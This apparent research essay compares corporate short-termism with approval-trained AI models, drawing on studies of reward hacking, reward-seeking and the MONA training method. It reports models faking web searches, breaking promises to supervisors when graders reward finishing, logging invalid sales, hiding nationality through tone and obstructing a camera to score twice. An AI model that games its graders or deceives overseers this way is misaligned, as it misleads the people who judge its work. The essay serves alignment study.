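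Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was new versions of Claude, a change in who gave ratings, or users' greater willingness to confide in Claude. The increase is therefore not evidence that approval training was making Claude worse.

The evidence for the third claim comes from separate findings. Users approve of flattering answers, such answers can distort their judgement, and at least one company's assistant became more flattering after the company gave user approval more weight. No single study of a commercial assistant follows the whole sequence from immediate ratings, through training, to its users' later losses.

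### Code that passes its tests

The closest AI counterpart to skipped maintenance is code that works now but is hard to change. Suppose a model writes a billing program and puts the sales tax rate in nine places instead of one. The program would produce the same correct bills and pass the same tests either way, and a reviewer with ten minutes might not notice the repetition. If the rate changes two years later, a programmer has to find all nine places, and missing one will produce wrong bills. If the rate never changes, the flaw may do no harm, just as a pipe that nobody inspected may turn out to be sound.

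Surveys of finished software could help show whether AI-written code is harder to maintain than code that people write, but not whether approval training is to blame. Models also learn to program from a huge amount of human code, some of it badly organised, and developers train them on automatic tests, which badly organised code can pass.

Training on tests could encourage code that is hard to maintain, even if no human rated it. The tests would still cover a shorter period than the code's consequences, so this could be short-termism in the same sense as a manager's cut to research spending. Better raters would not fix it, and developers would need tests that include later changes to the program.

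An experiment could separate these causes by training three copies of the same model, one on reviewers' immediate verdicts, one on automatic tests alone, and one on verdicts given after a second programmer had tried to modify the code. New programmers would then make the same changes to code from each copy, and the researchers would compare the hours they took and the errors they introduced. If code from the first copy were the hardest to change, training on immediate verdicts would be a likely cause.

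The experiments on immediate ratings described above do not show whether approval training makes AI-written code harder to maintain. *RLHS* trained its assistants only on advice to customers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a browser extension that put programming in its "other" category and did not ask for ratings of those conversations. One of their participants did mention running code that a chatbot had written, but running a program reveals faults that appear at once, and a badly organised program may run perfectly. The five premises make harder-to-maintain code a reasonable prediction, but the results for shopping advice and flattery are not evidence for it.

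## How a trained model differs from a manager

The argument's fourth premise covers both a manager, who is rewarded according to the measure, and a model, which is shaped by training on it. The corporate evidence can serve as a precedent only if the result stays much the same despite this difference and several others that follow from it.

### Choosing a bad trade and learning one

A manager who drops a good project to meet a forecast usually knows what the company is giving up, as Stein's model assumes.

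Training requires no such weighing. Suppose a model sometimes writes code that hides a flaw, and that raters score this code higher because it looks simpler. If β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and training finds the best balance between that penalty and the score, then

odds of a flawed answer after training = odds before training × e^(score advantage / β)

The table shows what happens when flawed answers score one point higher. The values are illustrative.

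| Weight on the penalty (β) | Flawed answers, if 1% at the start | Flawed answers, if 0.01% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 69% |

The training formula includes neither any loss the user later suffers nor anything the model foresees or wants. Flawed answers become more common because they scored well.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless real case. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's selectable "Nerdy" personality. In 76 percent of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to score answers with these words above other answers to the same problems. OpenAI didn't intend this, and the model needed no purpose of its own to develop the habit. The habit also spread beyond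 the Nerdy personality, as mentions rose in training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

GPT-5.1 picked up a worse habit through a similar accident. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes OpenAI's explanation that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour after release. A person who did this would probably be covering up laziness, but a faulty reward was enough to produce the behaviour in the model.

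This difference makes the AI case worse in some ways. A manager has to think of a cut and be willing to make it, whereas training can strengthen a harmful shortcut that nobody at the developer has thought of. Threats and appeals to conscience also have no obvious effect on a habit. However, a manager who knows that a cut is wrong has a reason to hide it, and a model acting only from habit does not. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers, for example, were visible to anyone who read them.

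### Chief executives about to leave

Most managers have something to lose if their decisions turn out badly, such as the value of their shares, their reputation or their next job. A model has no comparable stake, because what happens to a user after a conversation affects the model only if the developer uses it in later training.

The closest corporate case to a trained model is an executive who will leave before the costs of their decisions arrive. If a short horizon is enough to make people neglect the future, we would expect chief executives to cut research spending in their last years in the job.

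*Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) found that chief executives in research-intensive industries spent less on research in their final years. The cuts were smaller where the chief executive owned more of the company's shares, which fits the idea that a stake in the company's future restrains people. A company in trouble might both cut research and replace its chief executive, but Dechow and Sloan found no evidence that poor performance explained the cuts. They also found no matching fall in investments whose costs are spread over several years in the accounts, as one would expect if managers were trying to raise current profit. Terry later found a similar pattern around earnings forecasts.

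Other researchers have disputed the finding. *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* predicted that chief executives would cut investment before leaving, because their bonuses depended on current earnings. It found instead that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in their final years.

Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, argued that whether chief executives appear to cut research spending as they near departure depends on how researchers make the comparison. Most of the evidence for cuts came from comparing companies whose chief executives differed in age or time in office. If software companies spent heavily on research and hired young chief executives, while carmakers spent less and hired older ones, older chief executives would appear to neglect research even if none of them had ever cut a budget. When Cazier followed the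 same people over time, in a broad sample of large and medium-sized US companies, he found no evidence of cuts. Lammertink, in a student thesis, identifies the likely distortions as survivorship bias and the ages of the chief executives whom research-heavy companies choose.

Even if departing executives do cut research spending, their reasons may not be selfish. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that companies publish their research spending, so a board can see when a departing executive reduces it. It also cites a 2004 study by Cheng that found that board pay committees adjust chief executives' pay near retirement in ways that deter opportunistic cuts. These safeguards are only partial, because a board that sees spending fall may still not know whether the lost project was a good one. In the model in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of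 Short‐Termism*, managers manipulate performance more in their final years even under the best possible contract.

The evidence doesn't settle whether departing executives neglect the future. If they don't, something else must restrain them, perhaps their boards or a wish to leave the company in good order.

Shares give a manager a reason to care about the company in ten years, but also a reason to inflate this quarter's profit before selling. A model has neither reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder on a fixed wage works carefully because finishing quickly brings no gain, so lacking a stake does not by itself make the AI case worse. The harm comes from training, which pushes the model towards high scores whether or not it has anything to gain, and the model has no stake in the outcome to offset that pressure.

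### Professional norms and written rules

People often do careful work without an incentive because their profession has taught them to. The refinery head who refused to make all of BP's cuts may be an example.

A model's nearest equivalent to an engineer's norms is the set of habits it picks up from human text before approval training begins. Much of that text was written by careful people, including engineers who explain why pumps need servicing. These habits are the starting point in the formula above. If a model rarely hides flaws at first, mild training leaves the behaviour rare, as the last column of the table shows, but strong training can still make it common. An engineer's norms can also give way under pressure, but the engineer may notice and resign.

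Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its rules, the Model Spec, in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the rules have changed substantially since. The February 2025 version addressed the user's longer-term interests. According to *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), a third-party research note that quotes it, the assistant should not agree to everything and may politely push back when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". OpenAI compared the intended behaviour to that of a "high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own best decisions.

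OpenAI's published guidelines for its models resemble a professional code, and in some ways they are better, because they apply to every conversation and outsiders can read them and complain when a model breaks them. But OpenAI has explained that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, whereas a structural engineer's client cannot waive the building code.

A written rule also has no effect on a model until training or instructions make the model follow it. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was about two months old when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI had written the rule and then trained the model on a reward that worked against it, much as a company can publish a safety policy and still pay its managers for cutting costs.

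Developers can test whether models follow the rules. OpenAI has published test prompts covering every part of the Model Spec concerned with text. OpenAI describes the results as a low-resolution view, because the prompts are few for such a broad document and concentrate on simple, everyday situations. Such tests can show whether a model objects to a bad plan, but not whether the user was better off a year later, so they do not remove the delay between approval and outcome that causes the problem. It is unclear whether written rules restrain a model as well as professional norms restrain a manager. The answer probably depends on how much of the training reward agrees with the rules.

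### One error in many conversations

Different managers make different mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 plant managers has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a certain valve needs no inspection. The valve will go uninspected at about ten plants, and almost never at more than 20. If one AI model instead plans the inspections at all 1,000 plants and has a 1 percent chance of the same error, there is a 99 percent chance that no plant is affected and a 1 percent chance that all of them are.

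The average number of uninspected plants is ten in both cases. But a supplier who can replace ten failed valves in a week may need years to replace a thousand, so the second case is worse if losses grow faster than the number of failures. Managers share some errors because they take the same courses and, as at BP's refineries, obey the same orders. Companies also use models from several developers, and one model can answer the same question in different ways. The difference is therefore smaller in practice than in the example, but the AI case is still worse.

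One mention of a goblin in an answer does no harm, but repetition also makes a small flaw worth noticing. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many on average as other responses. OpenAI could calculate this because it had a vast number of answers from the same model, far more evidence than any board has about a single manager.

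Developers can also repeat what a model did and change one thing at a time, but a board cannot rerun last quarter with a different bonus formula. OpenAI found the source of the goblins by comparing answers to the same training tasks with and without the words, and checking which rewards favoured the answers that used them. It then removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety report on a later model, includes the calculator habit among its tests for deception. Correcting a model changes every copy of it, whereas a company has to persuade its managers one by one.

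Developers can correct a known error much faster than companies can, but someone has to notice it first. OpenAI first clearly saw its models' habit of using the word "goblin" in November 2025, and by the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, and the company had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit. Any user could see that word. A harm that takes two years to appear is harder to notice, and rerunning the model doesn't make it more visible, because a rerun shows only the model's answers. Developers therefore have no similar advantage in discovering deferred losses unless they collect evidence about what happened to users.

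### Two imaginary managers

Two managers each run a plant with a pump that needs a $50,000 service this month. The first knows the pump will probably fail within two years without it, but she leaves the company tomorrow, has sold her shares and does not need a reference. The second expects to stay for a decade and owns many shares, but he has never heard of maintenance and thinks pumps run until they stop. If neither has the pump serviced, both will report costs $50,000 lower than they should have been.

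Knowing about a later cost does not help if nothing makes a person care about it. The first manager's incentives would not make her service the pump, though professional pride might. The second manager does damage without any bad motive, and a stake in the future would not help him because he cannot see the danger. If his company promotes people for low costs, he will do well and other managers will copy him, so the company will select for ignorance without anyone choosing it.

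The two managers need different remedies. The first already understands maintenance, but paying her partly in shares that she could not sell for some years might change her mind. The second already has a long-term stake, so he would service the pump to protect his own shares if someone explained maintenance to him.

Goblins and the calculator habit suggest that a trained model can be like the second manager. A model might also be like the first, because nothing after the end of a training task affects its score. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* states this view strongly, claiming that training can teach models to pursue reward within a single training example. The author later told readers to discount much of the post, and commenters disputed other parts, so it is useful only as a statement of the view.

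The two managers can be told apart without asking about their motives. If both are told one day that an inspector will check the pump that afternoon, and another day that the inspector will check only the paperwork, the first manager will service the pump on the first day and tidy the paperwork on the other. The second will leave the pump alone both times, because he does not know what the inspector is looking for.

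### Whether current models aim at the measure

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran a similar test on AI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader, the process that scores its work, and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. A model can earn high rewards without one. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

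The researchers used versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and keeping the promise meant failing the task.

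The late version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 percent when they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar figures whichever grader the documents described. The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the leaders wanted honesty made little difference, while learning that the grader rewarded it greatly lowered the rate.

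The same trend appeared in matters of taste. Some documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and leaders who preferred double ones, or the reverse. Across 14 kinds of programming test, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents instead gave users and company leaders opposing preferences. The method also identified a model that outside researchers had trained with rewards it could get by cheating on tests. On one question of style, that model's behaviour shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model.

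This is the best available evidence that training can produce something like the first manager. It comes from one training run of one model, on mostly short tasks. OpenAI gave the released o3 safety training that these versions lacked. Training on the documents could have changed the copies in ways the researchers did not intend, although that would not easily explain why the late version reacted so much more than the early one. The researchers also had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, so finding no effect in another model would be hard to interpret.

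*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight tests that a model can exploit. In one, the model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. In another, a model working in customer service has to give every customer a link for rating it, and the researchers checked whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers. Every leading model they tried exploited most of the tests at least some of the time. These included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced.

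The researchers also compared four openly available models with versions given reasoning training, which mainly rewards checkable answers to mathematics and programming problems. The reasoning-trained versions exploited the tests between 32 and 170 percent more often. The average increase was about 300 percent on the programming tests but only 43 percent on the others, which suggests that much of the behaviour stays close to the kind of work that training rewarded. They could not tell how much came from specific tricks that training had reinforced and how much from a general style of reasoning.

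When the models were told directly not to log invalid sales, cheating on the quota fell almost to zero. This fits a manager who does the right thing once somebody explains it, but it also fits one who takes the instruction as a hint about what the inspector will check.

Some models write about graders as they work. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3 reasoned more and more about scoring and oversight during its training, even on tasks where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed. Such reasoning was rare in everyday use of ChatGPT, confirmed in well under one in a thousand sampled responses. In one test, both this reasoning and the falsifying of records had fallen sharply by the time OpenAI released the model. The researchers could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had merely stopped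 writing its reasoning down.

Inferring motives from such transcripts is difficult, and a forum post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes the researchers' interpretation of them. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* avoids some of this difficulty by studying how models play chess and noughts and crosses. Its preliminary finding is that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat as if weighing costs against benefits, which is closer to a manager's calculation than to a habit.

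Evidence from newer models has not settled the question. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of graders in about 5 percent of sampled training tasks, including some where neither the instructions nor the model's own text mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its score in training. This does not show that the model would act against its developers' wishes.

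A model that has only habits resembles the second manager, and what executives say about their motives is a poor guide to it. The fourth premise still holds, because the measure has shaped the model. The model's behaviour in tests should be a fair guide to its behaviour in use, since its habits do not depend on who is checking. Developers can also train a habit away once they have found it.

If a model aims at the measure itself, the corporate comparison fits much better. Stein's managers cut whatever investors cannot see, and such a model could do the same in situations its training never covered. Tests would be less reliable, because the model might behave well only where it expected someone to look. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a bad answer could also fail, by teaching the model what graders check without changing its aim.

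How closely a trained model resembles a calculating manager may depend on the task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and they looked for it mainly in programming, where automatic tests supply much of the reward. Human approval matters most in advice and conversation, where the best-documented problems, flattery and goblins, look more like habits than calculation. The resemblance is therefore strongest in the part of training that depends least on human approval.

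## Judging by forecast and judging by outcome

Training that counted later losses would discourage harmful shortcuts, whether a model took them out of habit or to score well on the measure. According to the argument's fifth premise, these losses do not lead to corrections in the measure or the agent. A judge can try to change that by estimating the losses in advance and including them in the judgment, or by waiting to judge until they appear. Investors and company boards have tried both approaches, and AI researchers have proposed both for models.

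### Share prices as forecasts

A share gives its owner a claim on all the company's future profits, so its price today should reflect them. Suppose investors knew that the invented company's $2 million research project would bring in earnings worth $3.8 million today. Keeping the project would make the company worth $1.8 million more than dropping it, or 1.8 cents a share. Managers who cared about the share price would keep it, even if that meant missing the quarter's forecast. On this view, the share price is a long-term measure, and pressure from investors should cure short-termism.

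In practice investors have to forecast from what they can see. In Stein's model their forecasts are right on average, but managers still sacrifice future profit to raise current earnings, because investors base their forecasts on those earnings.

Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023) argue in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* that managers invest too little because share prices reflect the value of their projects imperfectly. In their theory, underinvestment is worse when investors' information covers a different period from the one in which a project pays off. To test this, they used the text of companies' regulatory filings to estimate how far ahead each company's projects would earn money. Companies with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved, and companies with short-term projects invested more when short-term information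 did. Forecasts can therefore support long-term work, but apparently only as far ahead as investors have good information.

### Approval as a forecast

In far-sighted approval, an overseer makes a similar forecast about an AI's action, rating it by how useful it will likely be later. The overseer may be a person or another program, and developers train the AI to earn high ratings.

The idea goes back to the "approval-directed agents" that Paul Christiano described in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after a few hours' thought, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, it makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected these agents to fail gently. An agent with a lazy overseer would be lazy too, whereas an agent pursuing a badly specified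 goal might have a reason to hide the mistake.

The overseer also has to express how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer would instead rate a collapse at −1,000 and waiting at 0, the expected rating for driving falls to about −9 and the agent waits. A rater who only picks the better of two answers cannot record how much worse the other one is, which matters for harms like the rare plant accident.

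Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned far-sighted approval into a training method for tasks with several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it, sometimes giving distant ones less weight:

credit for a step = reward now + later rewards

MONA drops the later rewards and puts the overseer's forecast in their place:

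credit for a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer must approve the step without seeing what it leads to. The method therefore makes the agent more short-sighted than usual and leaves the planning to the overseer. Companies usually try to give their managers a longer time horizon instead.

### Three tests of the method

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in how far ahead they optimized.

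In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another when the program passed them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program then earns 0.5 against thorough tests and 1 against trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 1.4 and the trivial ones with 1.9, so trivial tests become more common. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it doesn't favor either kind.

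Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so they were trivial to pass. Its programs scored well on those tests and badly on a better set the researchers had kept back. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests and higher on the researchers'. They got no reward for writing thorough tests or trivial ones, much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder on a fixed wage.

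In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, but when the researchers changed her nationality to English, it warned that the same figures left an "extremely low margin". Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. Models trained with MONA came close to the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect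 their decisions.

The model hid nationality even without the penalty. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a block go in, so an agent could score twice by first obstructing the camera's view. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, an agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate forecasts, some planning horizons were long enough for an agent to do the task well but too short for it to cheat.

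These results are good evidence that removing later rewards removes the incentive to prepare a cheat several steps in advance. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work in products. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, because otherwise it was too good for training to improve it much.

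A model trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward, and some of the missing reward may be for excellent work that the overseer did not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol. Leading players at first took the move for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Froot, Perold and Stein's Company B has the same difficulty when it considers a good research project that its shareholders cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough.

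### When the agent supplies the evidence

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence its later rewards, but that it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. For instance, it might make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore does not prevent flattery, which takes only one step. Training on ratings of single answers already leaves out later rewards, so for ordinary conversation far-sighted approval would change only the question that developers ask the rater.

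That question may not help much. The customers in the shopping experiment were already forecasting when they gave their immediate ratings, and their forecasts were wrong because they relied on the assistant's own claims.

Investors have the same trouble with earnings that managers can inflate. Asking them to think further ahead would not give them better evidence, and might lead them to give the same figure even more weight. In Stein's formula, the further into the future investors project an extra dollar of current earnings, the more a manager gains by borrowing that dollar from future earnings.

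A better forecaster does not remove the problem either. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who uses a prediction market, in which traders bet on how a task will turn out. In the loan setting, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that anything was wrong. The overseer would then approve the summary and reinforce the trick. A share price has a similar weakness when investors try to predict what a company will report, or what other investors will pay, instead of what its projects are worth.

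A forecast should be more reliable when it rests on evidence the agent did not produce. A reviewer can read the code instead of the model's description of it, just as an inspector can open the pump instead of reading the maintenance log. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make single-step cheating more likely. But an overseer who ignores explanations will reject more good work that is hard to understand.

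Developers have one advantage over investors: training happens before release, so an overseer could spend far longer on a forecast than any user would. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using tournaments or even whole research projects to produce these forecasts. Developers could then train a reward model on the results. The forecasts would still miss any harm that none of the experts involved had thought of.

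Far-sighted approval also changes only what training rewards. If a model has already learned elsewhere to optimize for its grader, as o3 may have done, MONA would not strengthen that tendency but might not remove it either.

### Shares that vest over several years

Boards can instead make managers wait for the outcome. They pay executives partly in shares or options they cannot sell for several years, or promise extra shares for meeting long-term goals. In Stein's formula, a manager who cannot sell any shares this year has a π of zero and will keep any hidden project that returns more than 10 percent a year.

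Companies with longer-term executive pay may differ from others in many respects, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the effect of the pay. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) instead uses shareholder votes on 808 proposals for such pay at US companies between 1997 and 2012. A company where 50.1 percent of votes favour the proposal should be much like one where 49.9 percent do, so a difference that appears after the vote is probably due to its result.

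On the day of the vote, shares in companies that narrowly passed a proposal rose 1.14 percent relative to shares in companies that narrowly rejected one. This rise was the investors' forecast, and later results supported it. Annual operating profit was higher by 0.9 percent of assets from two to four years after the vote, compared with an average of about 11 percent of assets. Profit dipped in the year of the vote, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Research spending rose by about 0.4 percent of assets, roughly a tenth of its average level, and the companies obtained more patents.

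Scores on an outside index of how companies treat employees, customers, the environment and society also rose, mainly for employees and the environment. This is encouraging because injuries and pollution seem to accompany earnings pressure, but the index measures policies more directly than harm.

The main weakness is the small number of close votes, with only 65 within five percentage points of the threshold and 19 within two and a half. The estimated rise in share price ranges from 0.7 to 2.3 percent, depending on how close a vote must be to be included. The votes did not bind boards, but long-term pay rose after proposals passed. Flammer and Bansal also caution that the companies in the sample resemble large companies with activist shareholders, not listed companies in general.

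The result is also relevant to Terry's estimate that pressure to meet forecasts raises company value, because his model assumes that boards already choose the most valuable incentives. If they did, a vote urging them to change executives' pay should not have made their companies worth more.

Deferring executives' pay postpones the incentive to favor short-term results but doesn't remove it. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of an executive's equity vested. In the illustration of Stein's formula, the required return rises back to 47 percent once a manager can sell a tenth of the shares. Boards can spread out the vesting dates so that fewer shares vest at once, but then some vest in nearly every quarter. Shares that vest only after an executive leaves would avoid this and would also tie pay to the results of decisions made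 in the final year, but the executive might then lose money because of a successor's mistakes.

### Taking bonuses back

A company can also adopt clawback provisions, which let its board take back pay that executives earned based on figures the company later corrects.

*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared 236 companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks between 2005 and 2009 with similar companies that did not. After adoption, accrual management fell and real earnings management rose, so the total did not fall and may have risen slightly. The switch was concentrated in fast-growing companies and in those whose shareholders traded often, where managers face the most pressure to meet forecasts. Companies that increased real earnings management had higher profits and share returns at first, but the gains disappeared after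 three years.

The invented company shows why managers might switch from misstating accounts to cutting research. If they underestimate unpaid bills by $2 million, the company may have to correct its accounts, and the board can then recover their bonuses. If they drop the $2 million research project, the reported 50 cents a share is accurate, so there is nothing to correct. Clawbacks therefore penalise managers for misreporting earnings, but not for harming the company to reach an accurate figure.

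The evidence for switching is open to dispute, as it is with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Matching accounts only for differences researchers can measure, and some later studies attribute the lower research spending after clawbacks to better governance that stopped managers from overinvesting.

In October 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule requiring listed companies to have clawback policies. Companies must recover the excess pay whether or not the executive was at fault, as Wilson Sonsini's *SEC Adopts Final Clawback Rules* (2022) explains. The underlying statute covers pay from the three years before an accounting correction, and Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) argues that the SEC went further than Congress authorised.

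Researchers compared US companies' behaviour from 2019 to 2024. Chief executives' pay did not rise to compensate for the risk created by the new SEC rule, and companies did not move away from performance pay, according to Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025). Companies also hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees, according to University at Buffalo School of Management's *Federal regulation makes companies more honest*. These changes should make reported earnings more accurate, but investors still learn no more about projects that companies drop.

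Companies have recovered little money so far. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2026) reports that of 118 surveyed companies that disclosed the results of a recovery analysis, 19 had to recover pay, for a total of $9.8 million. The number of companies flagging a corrected error in their accounts fell from 206 in the first half of 2024 to 142 in the first half of 2026, according to *Clawbacks* (2026). Better accounting may explain part of the fall, but an article in the National Law Review, discussing an earlier drop, notes that companies may also disclose corrections in quarterly reports that do not carry the flag.

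### Rating AI work after its consequences

Deferred pay can change a manager's decision years before any loss occurs, because the manager anticipates it. A model that has only habits can't anticipate a loss, so the loss can change its behaviour only through later training, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. If a developer releases a new model every six months and a type of harm takes two years to appear, evidence about one model's answers arrives when its fourth successor is due.

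That evidence would still be useful, because developers can use hindsight ratings of one model's answers to train a later model that would otherwise give similar answers. But the later model may have developed different faults that don't appear in the old ratings. The delay is therefore least harmful for faults that persist from one model to the next, such as flattery.

Even when a loss appears, developers have to work out which answer caused it. Suppose a user relies on 200 answers in a year, and each adds a random amount to the year's result, with a standard deviation of one point. One type of bad answer lowers the result by a point. If developers could measure each answer's effect separately, they would need about 16 users who received the bad answer and 16 who did not to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they could see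 only the year's result, they would need about 3,100 users in each group.

A company with millions of users could find enough of them to detect the harm. But it would have to suspect the fault already, and to compare the groups fairly it would have to give some users the answer it suspected was worse. A harm half as large would also take four times as many users to detect.

Judging by outcomes can also teach a model to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing MONA's approval on outcomes. The model summarized a loan application, a fixed copy of the decision-maker made a decision from the summary, and the result became the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy's decisions followed the hints. The researchers therefore think hindsight ratings, like those in the shopping experiment, carry a risk for more capable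 systems. They prefer far-sighted approval combined with other methods for catching single bad answers.

The shopping and loan results are compatible because the agents had different amounts of control over the outcome. The assistant could not change whether a television had 8K resolution, so learning the truth corrected the rating. In the loan setting, the model's summary was the only information the decision-maker had. Hindsight ratings should therefore be safer for advice about facts users can check than for an AI agent that works for weeks on a company's computers and may write the tests and reports people later use to judge it.

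For such an agent, a longer horizon has the drawback that Farquhar and colleagues found in the grid. The more training counts later reward, the more it reinforces an early step that disables the camera. A developer can reduce that risk by having someone else measure the outcome with tools the agent cannot reach. Far-sighted approval uses a shorter horizon, which gives up useful strategies along with harmful ones, so the better choice depends on how well the developer can protect the measurement.

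### Too much visible care

Investors can see a research budget at once, but rewarding managers for long-term spending can still distort investment. *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1993) shows that managers who care about the current share price invest too little in the long run if investors cannot see how much they invest, and too much if investors can see the amount but not how productive it is.

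The excess arises because investors treat high spending as a sign of good prospects. Suppose that spending I million dollars brings later benefits worth 12√I million to a company with good prospects and 8√I million to one with poor prospects. The good company does best by spending $36 million, which gains it $36 million after costs, and the poor one by spending $16 million, which gains it $16 million. Suppose also that managers care equally about the share price and the company's true value.

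| Company and spending | True gain | Gain if investors think prospects are good | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prospects, $36 million | $12 million | $36 million | $24 million |
| Poor prospects, $64 million | $0 | $32 million | $16 million |
| Good prospects, $64 million | $32 million | $32 million | $32 million |

If investors took $36 million of spending as proof of good prospects, the poor company's managers would spend that much too, because they would get an average of $24 million instead of the $16 million they get by spending sensibly. They stop gaining from imitation only when the good company spends $64 million. The good company therefore spends $28 million more than it should, and loses $4 million of value, to show investors that its prospects are good. Terry's managers also overspend on research, but for prestige.

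Raters who reward signs of care could have a similar effect on AI models. A reviewer may see that a program comes with forty tests, long comments and a list of precautions, but not know whether any of them would help the next programmer. If the reviewer prefers programs with more of these features, training will produce more of them.

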